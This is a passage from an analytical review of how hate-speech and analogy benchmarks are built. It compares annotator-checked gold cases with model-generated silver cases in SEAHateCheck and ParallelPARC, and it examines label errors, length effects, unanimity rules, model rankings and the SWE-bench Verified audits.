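| Cases in the finished set | 13,579 | 19,802 |
| Judgements per case in the finished set | 3.6 | 0.06 |
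| Share of checked cases that passed | 83% | 72% |
| Judgements per accepted case if people check every case | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The silver set is larger than the gold set but took about one fortieth of the human judgements, nearly all because 98 percent of the silver cases were left unread. Checking them all would have taken about 59,400 judgements and yielded roughly 14,300 accepted cases. Each case needs three judgements, and 72 percent of silver cases pass, so each accepted silver case would need 3 / 0.72, or 4.2 judgements, compared with 3 / 0.83, or 3.6, for gold. Generated cases therefore need more judgements per accepted case than template cases when people have to approve each one, because more of them fail.

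Judging a silver case also takes more work. Annotators of gold cases answered questions about the label, the wording and the need for context. For silver cases, they also had to decide whether the text attacked the right group and fitted its functional test. Templates made these two checks unnecessary because the slot determines the group and the original English sentence determines the functional test.

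These figures leave out the cost of translating 655 templates into each language. Including it would favour generation if a builder could generate cases without the templates, but in this project the silver set also depended on those translations. Once a good set of templates exists, adding more groups costs little, and the resulting cases pass more often than generated ones.

### How good the silver cases were

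The team published average scores for each question the annotators answered. The table shows the share of individual judgements that were favourable, which under "label", for example, means the share that agreed with the intended label. The gold figures cover cases before filtering.

| Language | Label, gold | Label, silver | Natural, gold | Natural, silver | Right group, silver | Right functional test, silver |
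|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Tagalog | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Thai | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Vietnamese | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

On average, 15 percent of the judgements on silver cases disagreed with the intended label, compared with 3 or 4 percent for gold. The gold figure fell to zero in the finished set because the team removed every case with a dissenting vote. It did not filter the 98 percent of silver cases that no one read. Some of the silver disagreements will be one annotator against two others, so the share of wrong labels is probably lower than 15 percent. Even so, the disagreement rate is much worse than the estimated error rate of about 2 percent in SynthAVE's silver labels.

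The weakest result is how well the cases fit their functional tests. Suppose the prompt contains examples of hate phrased as a question and the model replies with "I can't stand [GROUP]". The label "hateful" and the group are both correct, but the case tests whether a detector recognises a plain statement. In Indonesian, annotators found that fewer than half of the silver cases tested what they were supposed to. This may not matter much for an overall accuracy score, but it matters a great deal for the individual functional tests. If half of the cases filed under "hate phrased as a question" contain no question, a low score on them is weak evidence that a detector struggles with questions.

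Poor command of the language doesn't explain this. The silver cases in Singlish scored 0.92 for the label and 0.96 for naturalness, but only 0.44 for the functional test, the lowest of all eight languages. The model could write convincing Singlish hate speech and still miss the specific form shown in the examples. SEAHateCheck had no equivalent of GPT-HateCheck's entailment filter.

The annotators judged fit reasonably consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted much like kappa) between 0.47 and 0.57. The crowd workers who did the same job for GPT-HateCheck had a kappa of 0.05. SEAHateCheck trained its annotators on 50 sample cases and included control items, some of which belonged to the stated functional test and some to a different one. Agreement on the control items was above 0.8, so the lower agreement on the silver cases mostly reflects how ambiguous those cases were.

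There is no equivalent score for gold cases. They should fit their functional tests, since translators worked from English sentences written for those tests. But a change of tone in translation can make a case no longer fit, as with the Thai sentences that were meant to be harmless but sounded aggressive.

### Were the generated cases more natural?

Native speakers found the silver cases less natural than the gold ones in all four languages, although the silver set was created partly for realism. The gap was 22 points in Indonesian, 18 in Tagalog and 10 in Thai. In Vietnamese it was less than half a point, or about one judgement in 300.

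Annotators often disagreed about which cases were unnatural. In Indonesian they objected in 29 percent of their judgements on silver cases, but with an alpha of only 0.14, so one annotator tended to object where the others did not. The regional differences between Jakarta and Surabaya may account for part of this. Low agreement makes it hard to say which cases are unnatural, though it does not explain why the silver cases attracted so many more objections than the gold ones. (For the gold cases and for Vietnamese, alpha is close to zero mainly because flags were so rare that chance alone predicts almost complete agreement.)

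The silver cases may still be closer to real posts in content while being clumsier in style, since the annotators' question about unnatural phrasing covered only style. Neither set was designed to test messages that mix two languages, such as Tagalog and English, although the team notes that this mixing is widespread online in the region and that people often use it to evade detection.

### What the acceptance rates count

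According to the stated rules, a silver case had to meet every condition for gold and also match its group and its functional test. If those rules were followed, part of the 11-point gap between 72 and 83 percent would come from the extra requirements.

However, the published numbers do not fit those rules. A silver case could pass only if all three annotators agreed that it fitted its functional test, so the share of passing cases cannot be higher than the share of favourable judgements on that question. For Indonesian, at most 47 of the 100 cases could have passed, but the reported rate is 72 percent, which also exceeds the share of judgements that called the text natural. The reported rate is also too high for Thai (75 percent against at most 70), Vietnamese (80 against 65) and, by a single case, Tagalog. The Indonesian rate probably counts only the cases on which all three annotators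 chose the intended label.

The pass rates reported for the gold set are also inconsistent. The text of *SEAHateCheck* gives 0.83, which matches 13,579 out of 16,415, while the rates in the main table average 0.89. (An appendix gives the number of annotated cases as 10,926, which is the figure for SGHateCheck.) Perhaps the table counts only agreement on the label, while the rate in the text also excludes cases flagged for unnatural wording or missing context. The table's rates for SGHateCheck equal the shares of unanimous cases that Ng and colleagues had published. If the flags fell at random among the annotators' judgements, removing every flagged case would lower the table's average to about 0.81, close to the 0.83 in the text.

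If this reading is right, there are two fairer ways to compare the sets:

| Rule for accepting a case | Gold: pass rate | Gold: judgements per accepted case | Silver: pass rate | Silver: judgements per accepted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators choose the intended label | 0.89 | 3.4 | 0.72 | 4.2 |
| Every condition stated for that set | 0.83 | 3.6 | 0.61 at most | 4.9 at least |

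The second row uses the average fit to the functional test as an upper limit on the silver acceptance rate. The true rate must be lower, because some of the cases that fit will have failed for other reasons. In Indonesian, each accepted case would need at least 3 / 0.47, or 6.4, judgements. In both rows, checked silver cases need more judgements relative to gold than they would at the headline rates.

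### How much 100 checked cases can tell

A pass rate from a sample of 100 cases is only approximate. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a rate of 0.72 is

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.088

or about 9 points either way. The true rate for Indonesian could therefore plausibly be anywhere between 63 and 81 percent, and its apparent difference from Thai, at 75 percent, means nothing. The gap between Tagalog at 61 percent and Vietnamese at 80 is too large to be explained by the sample alone. For the four languages together, with 400 cases, the margin shrinks to between 4 and 5 points. The gold rates come from thousands of cases per language, and their margins are about one point.

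A sample of 100 gives a margin of 9 points, which is good enough for deciding whether a silver set is worth having, but the sample is too small to show which of the 22 functional tests to trust. It contains four or five cases per test on average. Even if all five checked cases for one test fitted it, the true share of fitting cases could still be as low as 55 percent. Estimating the fit of every test in one language to within 9 points would have taken roughly 100 cases per test, or 2,200 cases and 6,600 judgements, which is more than half the judgements the team collected for an average language in the gold set.

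## SEAHateCheck: why models score differently on the gold and silver sets

SEAHateCheck tested twelve language models as hate-speech detectors on both sets. The models date from June 2024 to January 2025. Nine are small open models, and the others are OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Each prompt defined hate speech, listed protected groups for the language and asked the model to answer "Hateful" or "Non-Hateful". The gold scores cover only cases that annotators accepted, while the silver scores cover the whole, mostly unread set.

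### The scores

The team reports F1, which combines precision (the share of cases a model calls hateful that really are) with recall (the share of hateful cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but on a set that is 71 percent hateful, a model that labels every case hateful would still get 0.83. The published scores match the average of two F1 values, one for hateful cases and one for harmless ones, which avoids this problem.

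Scaled down to 100 cases, the Tagalog silver set has 71 hateful cases and 29 harmless ones. Of these, o3-mini correctly labels 62 hateful cases and 18 harmless ones. It therefore labels 73 cases as hateful, 62 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.86. The F1 for the harmless cases is 0.64. The two F1 scores average 0.75, in line with the published score of 74.8 out of 100.

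| F1, gold / silver | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.0 / 81.5 | 82.6 / 74.8 | 80.2 / 77.2 | 87.6 / 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 / 75.3 | 78.5 / 64.1 | 76.5 / 71.8 | 79.8 / 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 / 59.8 | 66.0 / 53.9 | 67.0 / 58.5 | 77.3 / 66.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 74.2 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 65.3 | 71.3 / 67.2 | 77.6 / 76.4 |

SEAHateCheck concludes that the silver cases bring "variability, colloquialism, and length that expose weaknesses hidden by gold cases". If that is right, the lower silver scores are closer to how the models would perform on real posts.

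### The models call fewer silver cases hateful

The team also published each model's accuracy on each functional test, and the pattern in these figures is more complicated than in the F1 scores. The table averages the accuracies over models and tests, excluding the test for slurs and a few tests or models that lack some gold results.

| | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog: hateful cases caught | 81% | 66% |
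| Tagalog: harmless cases cleared | 56% | 73% |
| Thai: hateful cases caught | 87% | 69% |
| Thai: harmless cases cleared | 56% | 75% |

The silver set's hateful cases are harder for models than the gold set's, but its harmless cases are much easier. These differences partly cancel out in F1, so the average falls by only 1 to 5 points. HateBERT's results followed much the same pattern on GPT-HateCheck's messages. Generated questions for the reading benchmarks CondaQA and DROP were also easier.

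The team's explanation, that the silver set is subtler, fits some of these results. In Tagalog, models detected an average of 84 percent of the gold cases that phrase hate as a question and 60 percent of the silver ones. But detection of plain statements of hatred, which should be among the easiest cases, also fell, from 80 to 65 percent. If subtlety were the main reason the silver set is harder, that rate should have fallen less.

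Detectors have a well-known tendency to flag text that quotes hate to condemn it, and the gold set reveals this weakness more clearly than the silver set. In Thai, the models correctly labeled 20 percent of these cases as non-hateful in the gold set and 46 percent in the silver set. Silver cases often didn't match the functional test they were meant for, so some of these may condemn prejudice in general terms without quoting any hate.

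There are at least three other explanations for the lower scores: wrong labels, the filtering of the gold set, and the length and wording of the generated text.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong. With two possible labels, the model earns a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. Its observed accuracy is therefore

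a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

In Indonesian, 17 percent of the annotators' judgements disagreed with the intended label. If 17 percent of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent will appear to have

0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.76

or 76 percent. It loses 14 points without making a single extra mistake.

The share of wrong labels could be lower or higher than 17 percent, because a disputed case may have one, two or three dissenting annotators. The reported Indonesian pass rate of 72 percent probably counts only cases where every annotator agreed with the intended label. If so, the 52 dissenting judgements fall on 28 cases, and between 12 and 24 of the 100 cases had a majority against the intended label. The 90 percent model would then appear to score between 71 and 80 percent.

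Wrong labels could explain much of the fall on hateful cases. In Tagalog, 20 percent of the judgements disagreed with the label. Assume the worst, that these all concern cases labelled hateful, so that 28 percent of those cases are really harmless. The average model would catch 81 percent of the truly hateful cases, as it does in the gold set, and would call 27 percent of the mislabelled ones hateful, as it does with the silver set's harmless cases. Its apparent detection rate would be

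0.72 × 81 + 0.28 × 27 = 66 percent

which is what the models achieved. The same worst case for Thai gives 75 percent, compared with an actual figure of 69, so in Thai something else must have contributed.

Wrong labels cannot explain why the harmless cases became easier, because they would lower scores on those cases too. Random label errors are also unlikely to change the order of the models. They pull every score towards 50 percent, which shrinks the gaps between models. In Indonesian, the gaps shrink to about 65 percent of their true size, so models with true scores of 90 and 80 percent would appear to score about 76 and 70. The better model stays ahead unless the two were nearly tied or the errors happen to favour the weaker one.

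Researchers can correct scores for label errors if they know how common the errors are. The possibility of correction is one factor in deciding how to divide a fixed budget between gold and silver test cases.

### Disputed cases

The team removed disputed and flagged cases, 17 percent of those checked, from the gold set but left similar ones in the silver set. This problem is separate from wrong labels because some disputed cases have no clearly right label, such as a sentence that one native speaker finds hateful and another finds merely rude.

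Cases that divide people probably divide models too, so removing them raises the gold scores. Imagine a model that scores 90 percent on the accepted gold cases and agrees with the intended label on only 60 percent of the rejected ones. On the unfiltered set it would score

0.83 × 90 + 0.17 × 60 = 85 percent

In this invented example, filtering accounts for 5 points, about as much as the average fall in Indonesian F1. The team could measure the real effect without new annotation by scoring the models on all 16,415 gold cases that people judged.

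### Length and wording

The silver cases average 15.6 words and the gold cases 10.4, excluding Thai, which is written without spaces between words. SEAHateCheck attributes the difference to the verbosity of language models and gives the Indonesian word "sangat" ("very") as an example of the padding. Indonesian shows the largest increase, from 8.3 words in the gold cases to 14.3 in the silver ones.

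Generated text is not always longer. In Tamil, one of the Singapore languages, the silver cases average 6.7 words and the template cases 7.2, and the silver cases are also slightly shorter in characters. The team attributes the lower word count to the model's limits in a language that packs several elements into one long word.

Similar differences appear outside hate speech. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compared students' coursework answers with answers from language models. On a short-answer question, the students' answers averaged 92 characters, while the machine averages ranged from 204 to 306. On a reflection exercise, the machine answers were about 3.5 to 5 times as long as the students'. The paper warns that a program meant to recognise machine-written answers may rely partly on their length.

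Extra length can affect a hate-speech test in different ways. Take the invented sentence "[GROUP] make me sick":

- **Padding can add cues.** "[GROUP] make me sick, they are disgusting and should all leave" contains more hostile phrases, and a detector needs to recognise only one.
- **Padding can dilute cues.** In "The bus was late again, lunch was cold, and honestly [GROUP] make me a bit sick sometimes", most of the words are harmless and the hostile part is milder.
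- **Length can reveal the label.** If harmless cases usually had 20 words and hateful ones 12, a detector could score well by counting words.

A model can learn the third shortcut only from labelled examples with the same pattern. The twelve models had not been trained on the silver set, so the shortcut probably did not affect their scores, but it could mislead anyone who trains a detector on part of the set and tests it on the rest. The published word counts are not split by label. Researchers could test for the shortcut by predicting each label from the word count alone and seeing whether this beats calling every case hateful.

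The other two effects work in opposite directions, so length alone does not show whether a case will be harder. *KNIGHT* (2026), a system that generates multiple-choice questions, cites studies in which language models did worse on longer medical exam questions and longer maths word problems. Its builders therefore made sure that their questions varied widely in length, which lets them report scores for short and long questions separately. But a longer exam question may also describe a more complicated patient, so lower accuracy on long questions may not be due to length.

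Across SEAHateCheck's four languages, neither length nor disputed labels follows the fall in F1 closely:

| Language | Average fall in F1 | Judgements against the silver label | Extra characters in silver cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.6 | 17% | 81% |
| Tagalog | 1.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Thai | 4.1 | 15% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 1.2 | 9% | 40% |

Thai cases grew the least in length, yet Thai scores fell nearly as much as Indonesian ones. Four languages are too few to rule out an effect of length, particularly because F1 obscures the opposite changes in hateful and harmless cases.

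### How to control for length

One control is to compare only cases of similar length. Suppose a detector gets 90 percent of short cases and 75 percent of long cases right in both sets. If 80 percent of the gold cases are short but only 30 percent of the silver cases are, the detector will score 87 percent on gold and about 80 percent on silver. Within each length group, its scores on gold and silver would be the same. For SEAHateCheck, the matched cases should also share a language, a functional test and a target group.

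A stronger control changes the length of an item and keeps everything else the same. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) does this with existing multiple-choice questions. For a question about the capital of France, one version lengthens the right answer to "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", and another lengthens a wrong answer in a similar way. Both versions require the same knowledge, so a model that does better on the first and worse on the second is responding to length. The paper also controls the length of the padded wrong answer to measure the effect of length itself.

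A similar test for SEAHateCheck could add neutral words to gold cases and trim silver ones. A native speaker would have to confirm that each edit preserved the meaning, because even words like "very" and "a bit" change the strength of an insult. The test would cover only length, since matching word counts would not remove the slang and different sentence structures in silver cases.

### Do the two sets rank the models alike?

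A builder who only wants to choose between models may accept scores that are too low, provided the best model still comes first. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. SEAHateCheck does not report this figure, so the correlations here are new calculations from its published scores. The table shows the Indonesian scores, with ranks in brackets. The last column corrects an apparent mix-up of names, explained below.

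| Model | Gold | Silver, as printed | Silver, names corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.0 (1) | 81.5 (1) | 81.5 (1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 (2) | 75.3 (5) | 75.3 (5) |
| Gemma | 80.4 (3) | 63.5 (9) | 75.9 (4) |
| SEA-LION, Gemma version | 78.8 (4) | 76.3 (2) | 76.3 (2) |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 (5) | 59.8 (11) | 59.8 (11) |
| Qwen | 73.9 (6) | 75.9 (4) | 63.5 (9) |
| SEA-LION, Llama version | 72.1 (7) | 68.4 (7) | 62.5 (10) |
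| SeaLLM | 70.3 (8) | 58.3 (12) | 76.3 (3) |
| Pangea | 68.3 (9) | 67.7 (8) | 67.7 (8) |
| Llama 3B | 67.4 (10) | 62.5 (10) | 68.4 (7) |
| Ministral | 66.5 (11) | 76.3 (3) | 69.8 (6) |
| Llama 8B | 65.1 (12) | 69.8 (6) | 58.3 (12) |

With the silver scores as printed, the squared differences add up to 206, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 206 / (12 × 143) = 0.28

The printed scores give 0.34 for Tagalog, 0.84 for Thai and 0.37 for Vietnamese. Outside Thai, the two sets seem to agree on little except that o3-mini is best.

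However, the silver scores contain errors. The Malay and Mandarin columns are identical for all twelve models, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. The team also writes that o3-mini dropped from 84.94 to 78.12 in Vietnamese, but 84.94 is its silver score for Vietnamese and 78.12 is its silver score in the Malay and Mandarin columns.

Seven of the twelve model names also appear to be on the wrong lines. The F1 scores can be estimated from the accuracies for each functional test. In Indonesian, SeaLLM correctly classified about 90 percent of the hateful silver cases and 60 percent of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of about 76. Its printed score is 58.3, and Ministral's is 76.3. In Indonesian, Tagalog and Thai, the same rearrangement of names brings all twelve printed scores to within about a point of the estimates. The mistake is probably in the silver F1 scores, because the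 Tagalog gold scores match the functional-test results under their printed names.

Correcting the names raises the correlations to 0.55 for Indonesian, 0.57 for Tagalog and 0.93 for Thai. Vietnamese rises to 0.45 if its names were mixed up in the same way. The average scores and the results for o3-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek are unaffected. The individual silver scores need checking against the released data or a later version of the paper before use, and the Malay and Mandarin columns are best ignored until then.

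The corrected rankings still differ, largely because some models call text hateful more readily than others. DeepSeek rarely does. In Tagalog, it caught 65 percent of the hateful gold cases but only 39 percent of the silver ones, and it had little to gain from easier harmless cases because it already cleared most of them. SeaLLM calls nearly everything hateful. It still caught 93 percent of the hateful silver cases, and the share of harmless cases it cleared rose from 14 percent on the gold set to 44 percent on the silver set. DeepSeek fell from sixth place to twelfth and SeaLLM rose from eleventh to fourth, although neither model's understanding of Tagalog had changed.

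Some of the other changes in rank mean very little. In Indonesian, for example, the models ranked second to fifth on the silver set score within about one point of each other. With only twelve models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and only the Thai correlation does.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The direct way to find out why the scores differ is to have people check a larger random sample of silver cases and then score the models on it again. With 1,000 cases per language and three annotators per case, this would take 3,000 judgements per language, about a quarter of what the gold set needed. The annotators should label each case without seeing the intended label and also judge whether it fits its functional test. The same answers from the models can then be scored in several ways:

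| Cases scored | Labels used | What the change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | Intended | Starting point |
| The whole sample | Majority of annotators | Wrong labels |
| Cases that pass the gold set's rules | Unanimous | Filtering |
| Passing cases that also fit their functional test | Unanimous | Cases that test the wrong skill |
| The same, matched to gold cases by length, functional test and group | Unanimous | Length and the mix of cases |

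Any remaining gap between the last row and the matched gold cases would come from wording and content. Only that gap could support the team's view that silver cases reveal weaknesses that templates miss. The scores should be reported separately for hateful and harmless cases, because opposite changes could again cancel out in a single F1.

The 400 silver cases that annotators have already checked would allow a small version of this test without further annotation. At the reported pass rate, about 288 of them met the team's standard. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the four languages together and 9 for a single language. The test could detect a drop as large as the 14 points that wrong labels might cause in Indonesian, but not the smaller effects of length. A sample of 1,000 cases per language would reduce the margin for each language to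 2.5 points before filtering.

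## ParallelPARC: accepting an item only when all annotators agree

SEAHateCheck kept a gold case only if all three annotators accepted it. ParallelPARC, which presents a pipeline for generating analogies between scientific processes, used the same rule for its gold analogies and reports enough of the votes to show what the rule removed.

Two processes are analogous if their parts relate to each other in similar ways. For example, electrons move through a wire much as water flows through a pipe, although electrons and water have little else in common. Earlier collections of analogies between full paragraphs had at most 18 examples, all compiled by hand. In *ParallelPARC*, Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024) used language models to produce hundreds.

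### How the pipeline works

The team started with 390 titles from an existing set of paragraphs about scientific processes. For each title, GPT-3.5 named a similar process in another field and listed the relations that the two share, then turned the list into a paragraph in a separate step. For "How does a solar panel work?" it proposed photosynthesis, in which sunlight powers chemical reactions much as it powers an electric current in a panel. When the team tried a single prompt for both steps, GPT-3.5 mostly copied the original text and swapped the nouns. For example, it wrote that money, like sediment, "is deposited again in a new place".

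Three attempts in each of four broad fields gave 4,680 candidates. The team dropped those with fewer than three shared relations, which left 4,288.

Seven crowd workers, chosen from twelve by a qualification test, then labelled 130 candidates, with three workers judging each. They decided whether the paragraphs were analogous and whether the listed relations were correct. From their votes, the team estimated that fewer than 30 percent of the candidates were analogies.

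ParallelPARC used GPT-4 as a filter to avoid paying people to read thousands of failed candidates. The prompt contained 30 labelled candidates, each with the number of workers, from 0 to 3, who had called it an analogy. GPT-4 then predicted that number for new candidates, and the workers labelled only those for which it predicted a unanimous vote, either 0 or 3.

Sultan and colleagues included the least likely candidates because they wanted to test the filter where it was most confident and to give the workers a balanced mix. They also hoped to collect convincing near misses, which are hard to write.

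### What 310 analogies cost

The workers labelled small batches until 310 candidates had three votes for "analogy". They labelled 828 candidates in total, which cost $1,804, or $2.18 per candidate and $5.82 per accepted analogy. The yield of 37 percent is a poor measure of how often GPT-3.5 writes a good analogy, because it depends on how many unlikely candidates the team chose to show the workers.

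Sultan and colleagues also list the workers' objections by number of votes, which lets readers reconstruct the votes. The counts add up to 958, so they include the first 130 candidates.

| Votes for "analogy" | Candidates | Unanimity | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 310 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2 | 108 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1 | 97 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0 | 443 | Rejected | Rejected |

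All three workers agreed on 753 candidates, or 78.6 percent, where coin flips would give 25 percent. Fleiss' kappa for these votes is 0.71. Agreement on a random sample of candidates would probably have been lower, because the filter had already removed those on which it expected the workers to split. (Automatic filtering also raises agreement on real texts.)

A majority vote would have produced 418 analogies from the same labels, 35 percent more than unanimity did. The 108 that unanimity removed probably differed from those it kept. Workers marked each analogy as close (the topics are related) or far. Far analogies made up 40 percent of the candidates with three votes and 47 percent of those with at least one. This implies that about 58 percent of the candidates with one or two votes were far, so the unanimity rule tilted the gold set towards pairs of related topics.

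### What the gold and silver sets contain

The unanimity requirement applies only to the analogies. Each of the 310 analogies also comes with two negative examples: a random paragraph on another subject, and a distractor that GPT-4 made by swapping two events that must happen in a fixed order. In one distractor, submarines interpret an echo before emitting any sound. The team didn't use rejected candidates as negatives, because an annotator may have rejected a good analogy over a mistake in the list of relations.

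Team members checked a sample of 100 distractors and found 80 correct. Ten came from paragraphs in which no event depended on another, and ten had other faults. Nobody checked most of the distractors outside the sample, so the gold set's distractors are mostly silver, and about one in five may be faulty.

The silver set has 403 analogies that GPT-4 accepted and no one read. GPT-4 agreed with the workers' majority vote on 85.1 percent of all candidates, but on only 79.5 percent of those it called analogies. Since the silver set contains only candidates that GPT-4 called analogies, the lower figure applies, which suggests that about 320 of the 403 would win a majority. If the proportion of those majorities that were unanimous matched the table, only about 240 would meet the standard for gold.

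### How models and people scored

The main test is to decide whether two paragraphs are analogous. Half of the 620 pairs are analogies, a quarter contain a random paragraph and a quarter contain a distractor. FlanT5-small, in the table below, is a very small model from Google.

| Percent correct | Overall | Analogies | Random | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 34.8 |
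| Gemini Pro | 73.9 | 79.7 | 100 | 36.1 |
| ChatGPT | 68.2 | 53.5 | 96.8 | 69.0 |
| FlanT5-small | 49.3 | 0 | 97.4 | 100 |
| FlanT5-small, trained on the silver set | 74.4 | 87.1 | 96.1 | 27.1 |
| People | 79 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| People, after seeing their mistakes | 92.5 | 95 | 100 | 80 |

Training on the silver set raised FlanT5-small's score by 25 points, and Sultan and colleagues conclude that the set is useful for training. However, the gain is weak evidence that the model learned what makes an analogy. It learned to recognise unrelated paragraphs but usually accepted a distractor, much like a program that rejects every random paragraph and accepts everything else, which would score 75 percent.

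GPT-4's 95.2 percent on the analogies is also somewhat flattering, since GPT-4 had helped to select them.

The people in this test were new workers who saw only the two paragraphs, without titles or lists of relations. By majority vote, they rejected 42 percent of the analogies in their sample, although all three original annotators had accepted every one. So an analogy that every trained annotator accepted was not always obvious to other readers.

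The new workers were level with GPT-4 before they saw examples of their mistakes, and afterward they scored 92.5 percent on 40 new pairs. The paper's headline 13-point lead for people over the best model compares this later score with GPT-4's score without examples. When GPT-4's prompt included five of its own mistakes, it scored 78 percent. With only 40 pairs, the human score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

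People did better from the start on a multiple-choice version, though they had already received the guidance. When all the wrong options were random paragraphs, people scored 100 percent and GPT-4 scored 95.5 percent. When the options included distractors, people scored 96 percent and GPT-4 scored 83.2 percent.

### Unanimity when annotators err independently

Suppose a task has two possible labels and three annotators who are each right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the possible outcomes are:

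| Annotators who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| 2 | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.1³ = 0.001 |

A majority vote gives the wrong label for the 2.8 percent of items on which at most one of the three annotators is right. Requiring unanimity keeps the 73 percent of items on which all three are right or all three are wrong. Of the kept items, about 0.14 percent (0.001 / 0.730) have the wrong label.

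Unanimity thus cuts the error rate to a twentieth and discards 27 percent of the items. Nine in ten of the discarded items would have received the right label from a majority vote. (The best number of annotators per item depends on the budget.)

### Unanimity when some items are ambiguous

The calculation assumes that every item is equally hard to label. Suppose instead that 80 of 100 items are clear and annotators choose the intended label for them 95 percent of the time. The other 20 are ambiguous, and annotators choose the intended label only 60 percent of the time. The builder keeps an item only if the annotators confirm its intended label:

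| | Clear items | Ambiguous items | Ambiguous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Majority confirms the label | 79.4 | 13.0 | 14% |
| All three confirm the label | 68.6 | 4.3 | 6% |

The last row follows from 80 × 0.95³ and 20 × 0.6³. Requiring unanimity makes the benchmark cleaner but leaves far fewer borderline cases in it.

The rule keeps 73 percent of the items in this example too, so a builder who looks only at the pass rate can't tell whether it removed random slips or mostly one kind of item.

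The change can also narrow the gap between models. Two models might both answer 95 percent of the clear items correctly, while one gets 80 percent of the ambiguous items right and the other 60 percent. They would be 4 points apart on the original set but only 1.2 on the unanimous one.

Hate speech data show a similar shift. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, whose annotators labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, they disagreed on 68 percent of the offensive posts, 51 percent of the hateful ones and 36 percent of the normal ones. Keeping only unanimous posts would shrink the set from 1,924 to 974. The offensive share would fall from 28 to 18 percent, and the normal share would rise from 41 to 52 percent.

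Models tend to score better on items that all annotators agree on. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) had five crowd workers relabel each of 1,173 tweets from a contest in which most systems had scored an F1 above 0.90. F1 was higher on the tweets with more agreement.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

The 0.14 percent error rate also depends on the annotators making mistakes independently. Suppose unclear guidelines lead all three to the same wrong label on 2 percent of items, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. About 2.9 percent of the unanimous labels would then be wrong, roughly twenty times the earlier rate. A majority vote would have an error rate of 4.7 percent, so requiring unanimity would now cut the error rate by less than half.

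SWE-bench Verified shows how much a unanimous check can miss. Each of its 500 programming tasks requires an AI system to fix a real software problem with a solution that passes hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed any task that drew a serious objection from even one of them. This eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict but accepted that to be more confident in the tasks that passed.

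OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a later audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent had serious faults, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Three reviewers had previously passed each of these roughly 82 faulty tasks, which make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

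If each of the original reviewers had independently caught 90 percent of the faulty tasks, together they would have missed only one or two. To miss 82 independently, each would have had to overlook about 40 percent of the faulty tasks. It seems more likely that some faults were hard for everyone to see, especially before a strong model had tried the task many times. The audit may also have applied a stricter standard.

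### Is disagreement noise or information?

Whether to discard disputed items depends partly on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, which surveys what different people believe. Under the prescriptive approach, a split vote suggests that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines don't settle the case. Either is a reason to leave the item out of a test of clear rules.

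Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 plainly dangerous requests for *SimpleSafetyTests*, a prescriptive benchmark, and had three trained annotators judge 3,000 model responses to them. All three agreed on 2,750 responses, or 92 percent, with a kappa of 0.83. The team used majority labels, but with material this clear, requiring unanimity would have removed only 8 percent of the responses. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in Urdu, lost a similar share because it kept only the 90 percent of usable questions on which pairs of annotators agreed on the answer.

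Some researchers object to discarding disagreement because they question whether every item has one right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that people also disagree because a judgement is subjective or several answers are plausible. On this view, removing disputed items makes a benchmark describe human judgement less accurately. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe approaches that treat disagreement as information.

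Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, point out that a majority vote can hide minority views and can overrule an expert who is outnumbered. Requiring unanimity keeps the majority from overruling the expert, but it discards any item on which they disagree, so the finished benchmark contains no case in which the expert sees something the others miss.

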